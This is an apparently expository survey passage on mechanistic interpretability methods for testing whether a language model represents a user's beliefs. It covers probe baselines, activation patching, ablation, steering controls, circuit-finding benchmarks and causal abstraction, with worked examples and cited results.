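Suppose a model represents "the user thinks it's Sydney" by raising the activations of four neurons by the same amount. A researcher would report four components if they listed neurons but one if they looked for directions, even though the model is the same in both cases.

The effect can be very large. Arora and colleagues looked for the components that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They needed about 100 times as many components when they used the feed-forward layers' outputs as when they used the neurons' activations, the values just before the layer compresses them. Neurons differ from the entries of the output vector in that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 neurons accounted for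 almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

Translating between units does not remove the problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda noted in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a single sparse-autoencoder feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. Feature splitting can turn one representation of a user's belief into separate features for beliefs about geography, medicine and sport. A researcher who found different features active in each subject might report that the trait has a different mechanism in each, when the autoencoder had simply split one representation.

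A linear probe can also undercount mechanisms. If two separate sets of attention heads add to the same direction, the probe will find one direction and won't show that two mechanisms contribute to it. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need to use the same kind of unit on both sides, and even then the number of units isn't necessarily the number of mechanisms.

### Decoders that answer in words

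All of these units give researchers numbers to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models as decoders that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An experimenter could ask such a decoder what the user thinks the capital is, without first training a probe for each city. Earlier decoders were trained on narrower tasks, such as describing a model's beliefs about its user. An answer in words can also express a whole proposition, which makes these decoders attractive for recording the attitudes that interest Chalmers.

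A decoder is also a powerful probe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If the decoder can recover the user's words "I think it's Sydney", it can give the right answer even if the model has no separate representation of the user's belief. A well-known study of user attributes shows that simple linear probes can have a version of the same problem.

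### High accuracy from the wording alone

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, investigated whether Llama-2-Chat-13B represents the person it is talking to. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained two sets of linear probes to recover the attribute from the activations. The reading probes used activations taken after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The control probes, intended for steering, used activations from the end of the user's message. Accuracies ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, which the team took as evidence that the model had a "user model".

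Garg took the released conversations and trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters, without any language model. It did about as well:

| Attribute | Chance | Wording, whole conversation | Wording, user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
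| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the wording classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The chatbots playing the users had instructions to display the attribute, so it showed in their wording. The classifier also relied partly on the writing style of the particular chatbot. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. No one has published probe scores for that harder test.

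Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. A model can infer a user's age only from what the user writes, so a probe would score about 0.98 on these conversations if the model inferred age successfully. The score would be the same if the model merely carried the telltale words forward in its activations. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, as Garg also concludes.

A better experiment would train the probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this for truth, training probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and testing them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes scored 0.97 on this transfer, while Garg's wording classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing. For age, an experimenter could train on users who mention homework or pensions and test on users who say they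 were ten when the Berlin Wall fell. Word patterns from the first group would help little with the second.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling

Garg's general proposal is to compare every probe score with two reference points. The floor is how well someone could predict the property from simple information O, such as the wording. The ceiling is how well someone could predict it from the full input I. For a numerical property T,

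floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), and

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T) is the variance of the property, and E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains, on average, for someone who knows O. If O removes 60% of the variance, the floor is 0.6. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categories such as gender, accuracy replaces explained variance. The experimenter should choose O to suit the question before looking at the probe scores, then train a simple classifier or regression on O with the probe's training examples. The ceiling is often harder to estimate, because it may require knowledge that the training examples don't contain. In those cases, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A weak classifier for the floor raises U and makes the probe look better than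 it is.

One example is the claim that Llama-2-70B represents where places are. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone gives a floor of 0.61, and the probe scores 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.30 / 0.39, or 77%. For places in New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the probe scores 0.36, so U is about 4%. When the headroom is very small, as with the user attributes, a difference of one or two points changes U a great deal, so comparing the raw scores is safer.

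A probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen, even if the representation has not deteriorated. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for how much total information the studies provided. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 82% of the headroom, compared with 78% before. Similarly, a probe for a user's belief may do badly on a conversation with only faint hints because no reader could do much better.

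### Information that the model does not use

Even a probe that scores well above its baseline shows only that the information is present. An early layer can write information that stays in the residual stream, and a probe can decode it even if no later layer reads it.

Chen and colleagues' reading probes were more accurate than their control probes for every attribute, but the control probes' directions worked better for steering the model's replies. This suggests that a probe's accuracy does not measure how much its direction influences the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama-3.2 3B, found that probes could read a user's age group accurately from the activations. Yet steering the model towards the correct group made it better at acting on the user's age, which suggests that it had not been making full use of information it already had.

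A probe can read a state from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that state. The specification for tracking a user's belief requires the state to alter the reply, which no probe score can establish, however high.

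## Testing whether a component does the work

Researchers test whether a model uses a state that a probe can read by changing activations during a run and measuring the effect on the output. They usually start with large parts of the network, because one test can then rule out many components. They typically patch the whole residual stream first, then patch single attention heads, then ablate the heads that seem to matter, and finally steer the model along the candidate direction.

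### Patching the residual stream layer by layer

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the property of interest. Suppose the user in the source prompt thinks Australia's capital is Sydney, the user in the target prompt thinks it is Melbourne, and both prompts end with "Which city do I think is the capital?" The experimenter runs the model on each prompt and saves the activations from the source run. The experimenter then runs the target prompt again, replacing the residual stream at one layer and token position with its value from the source run. The later layers recompute everything that depends on the replaced value.

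The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Sydney" minus the logit for "Melbourne". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target).

In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is +3 in the source run, −2 in the target run and +1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch moved the logit difference 60% of the way from its value in the target run to its value in the source run.

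The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position. Some results are predictable, because replacing the city's vector before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt, and replacing the last position's vector after the final layer copies the source run's answer. The results from the layers in between are the useful ones. If patching works at the city's position up to layer 12 and at the last position from layer 17, attention heads between those layers probably move the information to the last position. This doesn't show that layer 12 works out the user's belief, because the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers added.

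Patching only the last position would miss the early part of this route. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, or the patch will put information in the wrong place. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lets researchers choose the position separately for each prompt, because the correct option in a multiple-choice question moves when the question gets longer.

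### What the source prompt and the measure pick out

Patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the target prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from an Italian version of the prompt locate where the model represents the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate where it represents the landmark. The same applies to beliefs. If the target prompt contains "I think it's Melbourne. Ravi thinks it's Sydney", the choice of source changes the question:

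| Source prompt | What the patch can trace | Answer if the patch takes full effect |
|---|---|---|
| I think it's Perth. Ravi thinks it's Sydney. | Which city the user has in mind | Perth |
| I think it's Sydney. Ravi thinks it's Melbourne. | Who holds which belief, with the same two cities present | Sydney |
| I reckon it's Melbourne. Ravi thinks it's Sydney. | The wording only | Melbourne |

The last row is a control. If patching from it changes the answer, the patch is disturbing the model in a way unrelated to the belief.

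Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those words with similar ones. When they patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swapping words instead.

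They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because probabilities can hide components that push against the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a component that raises a logit by 2 might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

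### Patching single heads

Once the layers are known, the experimenter patches the output of one attention head at a time. The best-known result comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. In this task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary".

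Patching a head normally affects everything after it, so a high score may reflect an indirect effect. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which sends the altered output only to chosen later components. Working backwards from the output, they found three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it. Four other heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and earlier heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. The full circuit has 26 heads.

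A high patching score shows that a head affects how the model's output differs between the prompts, but it doesn't show what the head does. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

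### Sufficiency and necessity

When only one of two prompts produces the behaviour, the direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the working run into the failing run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failing run into the working run tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. Both results depend on the other activations in the run that receives the patch.

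Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient, but restoring the head's output is not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

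The pattern reverses when two heads can each supply the answer alone. Restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, corrupting components finds all the parts that must work together but can miss alternatives, while restoring components finds all the alternatives but can miss parts that must work together. Both methods find components whose effects add up.

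In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the effects of restoring and corrupting each head in GPT-2 small. Restoring one name mover head in the failing run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head, but corrupting the same head in the working run lowered the difference by only 0.29. They attribute the gap to interaction, meaning the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

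The interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations. On a grammar task in which one word changed between singular and plural, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task in GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names in the failing prompt, the correlation was 0.15. Closely matched prompts therefore make results easier to interpret, but they can also hide components. For example, if the failing prompt still repeats a name, some heads that detect repetition no longer stand out.

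### Ablating the candidates

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model does. Researchers commonly replace the component's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt (resampled ablation). Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output. But a mean preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

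The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampled ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. A researcher who used only resampling could have wrongly concluded that each band had its own specialised mechanism. In other cases the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts that teach a model to add one to every sum. With all three replacements, ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy.

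Ablation and patching can disagree because they remove different things. Suppose an attention head contributes the information that the answer is a city. This contribution is the same for Sydney and Melbourne, so patching the head between the two prompts has no effect, while ablating it may ruin the answer. An ablation result therefore needs a control to distinguish an effect on the trait from general damage.

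In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two controls on six tasks and five models. The first compared ablating a task's circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix. For most tasks, ablating the circuit had a larger effect. The second compared it with ablating the other tasks' circuits. When circuits were made of heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits under one search method, and by 5.4 points more under another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. For a user's belief, the equivalent check would be whether ablating the candidate components also damages arithmetic or answers about Ravi.

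### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction d to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αd.

The direction can come from a probe or a difference of means, and α sets the strength. The experimenter varies α and measures the behaviour and the fluency of the text. If a "user thinks it's Sydney" direction makes the model correct a belief about Sydney that the user never expressed, then the later layers can respond to that direction in the expected way. This does not show that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts, where the activations may never move so far along it.

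Any large vector may disturb a model enough to change its replies, so the standard control is a set of random vectors of equal size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control to test a vector for analogies in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Random vectors left one rating of the replies at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. In two further controls, adding the analogy vector increased the use of analogies on creative writing prompts that didn't invite them, and subtracting it weakened analogies on prompts that did.

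The random baseline isn't always zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) moved models between Chinese and English, and some of the larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English under random vectors. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages gave a score of 65.87 on a set of maths problems, but random vectors of the same size gave 62.43. Only the difference of about 3.4 points can be attributed to the language-specific directions.

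### Searching many connections at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. Li and Subramani's largest model by this count, Qwen3 4B, has 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, and the models they studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The number of connections between components grows faster still. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

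estimated effect = gradient · (source activation − target activation).

The gradient shows how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the target value to the source value, which is often wrong for a large change. A common improvement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two values; Mueller and colleagues used five.

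According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in GPT-2. The same components caused errors in both the calibration and the test prompts, so a researcher can identify them and measure their effects exactly. Gradient methods are best for shortlisting components, which exact patching can then check.

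### When a set of components counts as the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit C in a model M. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated.

- A faithful circuit performs about as well as the whole model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- A complete circuit keeps matching the model when the same components K are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every choice of K.
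- In a minimal circuit, every component makes a difference, at least once some other set of components has been removed.

Completeness matters when a trait has heterogeneous realisers. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, C₁ and C₂, and either can produce the answer alone. A circuit containing only C₁ is then perfectly faithful, and a researcher could easily take C₁ for the only realiser. Removing C₁ from both the circuit and the model reveals the mistake, because the circuit is now empty but the model can still produce the answer using C₂.

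The 26-head circuit was faithful, reproducing 87% of the model's logit difference. It also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. Each head passed the test for minimality, though some contributed little more than 1% of that difference.

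Later work usually expresses faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the measure of performance and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues apply the same ratio to the model with the circuit removed and call the result completeness, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. This is quicker to compute than Wang and colleagues' version, but it tests only one choice of K.

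Neither ratio has to stay between 0 and 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. A circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out heads that push towards the wrong answer, such as the two "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small. Groups of heads can also behave very differently from their members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by about 4.8. The other heads helped when the circuit was intact and pushed towards the wrong name when it was ablated.

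### How well searches recover known circuits

Properly testing a method for finding circuits requires a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the names task with a circuit they had specified, then scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. The best gradient method scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, below the 0.44 scored by a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

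In ordinary models, a method's score was how far its circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 was ideal. The best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 on the names task and 0.18 on difficult science questions, while random circuits scored about 0.7. Exact patching was among the best on GPT-2, with 0.02. A method that is good at finding circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour can therefore still be poor at finding the true connections in another.

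*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants made progress by averaging the scores from several methods and by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. The gains were uneven. The second approach scored 0.01 on the names task in Qwen-2.5 but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compared automated searches with Wang and colleagues' hand-verified circuit. Its own method recovered more of the circuit than the others did. Methods that learn which components to keep did especially badly, even when they could select up to 200 components.

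Comparing circuits across models or tasks is risky because search methods disagree. Li and Subramani's two methods both used gradients or a close substitute, yet for the same task and model, the two circuits shared only 23% of the heads and blocks found in either. With a single method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. If one team searches Llama with one method and another searches Qwen with the other, they should expect to find different circuits even if the mechanism is the same.

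### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation with a different set-up, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from an original 2.57. When they ablated the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

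Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found layers compensating for one another in models trained without dropout, which counts against that explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found compensation for many heads in the later layers, though it was usually partial.

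A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. The remedy is to remove the main candidates and then measure every other component again. Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the candidates are removed. This ranked the eight known backup heads above the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUROC fell to 0.40. When they removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups couldn't compensate, performance dropped sharply.

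Among the heads labelled as backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the name movers, and three whose effect stayed about the same. Those three already contribute when the name movers are intact, so they are better described as part of the normal mechanism than as backups.

### When an edit leaves the normal range

All these tests assume that an edited model still works normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a serious problem if the edit switches on a pathway that the model never uses on real text, because the expected answer then appears for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed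 how this can happen when researchers patch only a subspace to test for a named variable.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to test which checks would detect them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. An obvious check is to measure the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this check did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46, because edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than edits that worked properly.

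Testing neurons later in the network was more useful. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. If the edit depends on unusual activity, most of the preference should disappear. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unusual.

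In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The figure was about 30% for one kind of edit in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. For those edits, Liu and Chen had excluded the subspace most likely to contain the real signal, but the search still found interventions that counted as successful.

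## Matching a hypothesised algorithm to the network

Patching and ablation can show that part of the network affects an answer, but not what that part holds. Suppose a patch changes where a model predicts that Sally will look for her marble. The patched activations might hold Sally's belief, whether she saw the marble move, or just the name of a container. To tell these apart, researchers write a small algorithm that gives the right answers, then propose which part of the network holds each of its variables. They then check whether editing a variable in the algorithm gives the same answer as editing the matching part of the network.

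### What causal abstraction requires

An algorithm for the marble story needs four variables: where the marble starts, where Anne moves it, whether Sally saw the move, and where Sally believes the marble is. Its rules are short:

belief = end if saw = yes, and start if saw = no; answer = belief.

An alignment assigns a separate part of the network to each variable, with a rule for translating the activations of that part into values such as "basket" or "yes". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory of when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The core requirement is

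τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i).

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm. Editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the state first and then making the corresponding edit to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not establish where the network represents each variable. The location comes from the alignment, which assigns each variable a separate part of the network. An algorithm that meets the requirement with such an alignment is called a constructive abstraction.

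### An interchange intervention on a story

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. Take two stories, each followed by "Where will Sally look for the marble?"

- Base: Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves. Anne moves it to the box.
- Source: Sally puts the marble in the drawer and stays. She watches Anne move it to the jar.

The correct answers are "basket" and "jar". The experimenter copies the activations of the part under test from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts a different answer for each variable that the part might hold:

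| What the copied part holds | Values after the edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Sally saw the move | start = basket, end = box, saw = yes | Box |
| Where the marble started | start = drawer, end = box, saw = no | Drawer |
| Sally's belief | belief = jar | Jar |
| None of these | Unchanged | Basket |

"Box" and "drawer" are the most informative results because neither is correct for either story. "Jar" is weaker evidence, since the copied part might hold whatever answer the model was about to give rather than Sally's belief. Changing the question in the base run to "Where is the marble now?" tests which of these it holds. The answer should stay "box" if the part holds Sally's belief, but would still be "jar" if it holds a finished answer.

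Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the edited model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If 180 of 200 edited runs match the prediction, the IIA is 0.90. Chance-level IIA depends on the number of possible answers.

A middling IIA is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, and tested whether one early location held the final verdict. They used only inputs that the model judged correctly, so that any failure would count against the hypothesis and not the model's ability. The IIA was about 0.78. When they grouped inputs whose activations could be swapped successfully in both directions, "A and B" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other. In the first group the verdict always equals C, so a location that tracked only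 C would appear to hold the verdict. An IIA of 0.78 for a hypothesis about a user's belief could likewise mean that the hypothesis holds for some kinds of prompt and fails for others.

### Learning where the variable is

The part that holds a variable need not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both true, written as 1. It computes two hidden numbers,

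h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden numbers (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ held the first input, copying it from the source should make the answer "true". The edited pair is (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network does hold the first input, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which mixes the two hidden numbers.

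Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. It uses the edit

h′ = h + RᵀR(h_source − h).

The rows of R are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Multiplying the difference between the two states by R gives how far they differ along each row's direction, and multiplying the result by Rᵀ turns it back into a vector with as many entries as the original state. The edited state therefore matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along all directions at right angles to them. In the tiny network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34), and the two states differ by 1 along it. The edit gives (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true" as predicted.

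For a real model, the experimenter starts with random directions, applies the edit to many pairs, and adjusts R to make the predicted answers more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed. The experimenter also has to choose a layer, a token position and the number of directions, although Boundless DAS, a version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of directions.

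Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that reports whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects within each pair are the same in both pairs or different in both. For the algorithm that first judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the best IIA on the training pairs was 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a search through groups of neurons. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 0.5, which is chance, so the method did not fit every hypothesis equally well.

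A subspace with a perfect score may still not store the hypothesised variable. In the language model BERT, the same study found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into a part for each word. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation. A subspace that passes the test for Sally's belief might similarly store "start", "end" and "saw" in separate parts, so any subspace that passes is worth trying to split.

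The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carried digit in arithmetic in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces covered just over half of all dimensions, but on new problems the edit produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The model might still represent the carry elsewhere, or in a form that the search can't find.

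### The objection from flexible mappings

The edit above assumes that variables lie along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible mapping between activations and variables. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, provided that four further conditions hold:

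- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Each layer has some activation that would lead to any given output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

The reason is that the mapping can act as a lookup table. If no layer loses information, every text produces its own activation, and the table can label that activation with whatever values the algorithm assigns to the text. After a swap, the table has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation that leads to the predicted answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute to the network. Powerful probes raise the same worry, which many researchers had hoped interventions would remove.

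Sutter and colleagues also trained small reversible neural networks as flexible mappings. They used Wang and colleagues' names task, with an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model they tested, an eight-layer mapping scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

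Flexible mappings also removed evidence about location. With linear mappings, the variables in the pair-comparison task were easy to manipulate in the first layer of a small network and hard to manipulate in the third. With flexible mappings, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so a researcher could learn very little from it about where a realiser is.

### How far the replies go

The usual reply is to allow only linear subspaces. A linear map can select "start" and "saw", but it can't combine them into a belief by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model realises non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such variables. In Sutter and colleagues'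 experiments, the scores of linear mappings roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task.

Requiring the mapping to be linear helps a great deal, but it isn't enough to rule out spurious matches. Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the linear search on networks with random weights. It failed when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search could use more accidental structure. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

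Editing activations along a single direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. Suppose that changing the input changes only the first number, from 0 to 1, while the output depends only on the second, which stays at 0. Copying both numbers from the run with the changed input into the original run does not affect the output. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) adds 0.5 to each number, which changes the output. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the edit. Here that leaves the direction (0, 1), along which the two runs do not differ, so the effect disappears.

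Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions Makelov et al. found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces. The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about when it should count against an explanation.

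Researchers can also compare the learned subspace with random ones of the same size, as in the steering control. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using stories about what characters believe. The trained subspaces fully controlled the answer, while random ones had almost no effect. This test is fairly easy to pass because training selects the best of a vast number of directions, whereas a random subspace is a single draw. Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights is a stricter control.

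Copying the entire state is another useful baseline and requires no training. On the CausalGym benchmark, learned subspaces typically scored two to three times as high as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose the output in the two-number example depends equally on both numbers. Copying the whole state then has an effect of 1, while the best single direction has an effect of 1.21 and the remaining direction −0.21. Much of the excess in real models came from the training objective, which rewarded larger effects. It mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the subspace to match the network's own effect. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a subspace holds the variable.

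Transfer to untrained cases is a stronger requirement. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible mapping failed, as expected of a lookup table. Testing on new sentences with the same names would have been too easy. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on beliefs stated in the text and tested it on beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw, and vice versa. In base models, each subspace had 74% to 97% as much control over the other kind of belief as over the kind it was trained on.

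Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The mapping may have overfitted, or the model may use a different mechanism in the new cases. Requiring transfer, like requiring uniformity, would exclude mechanisms that each realise the trait in only some cases, so it is better to train a second subspace on the new cases and then apply the other checks to both subspaces.

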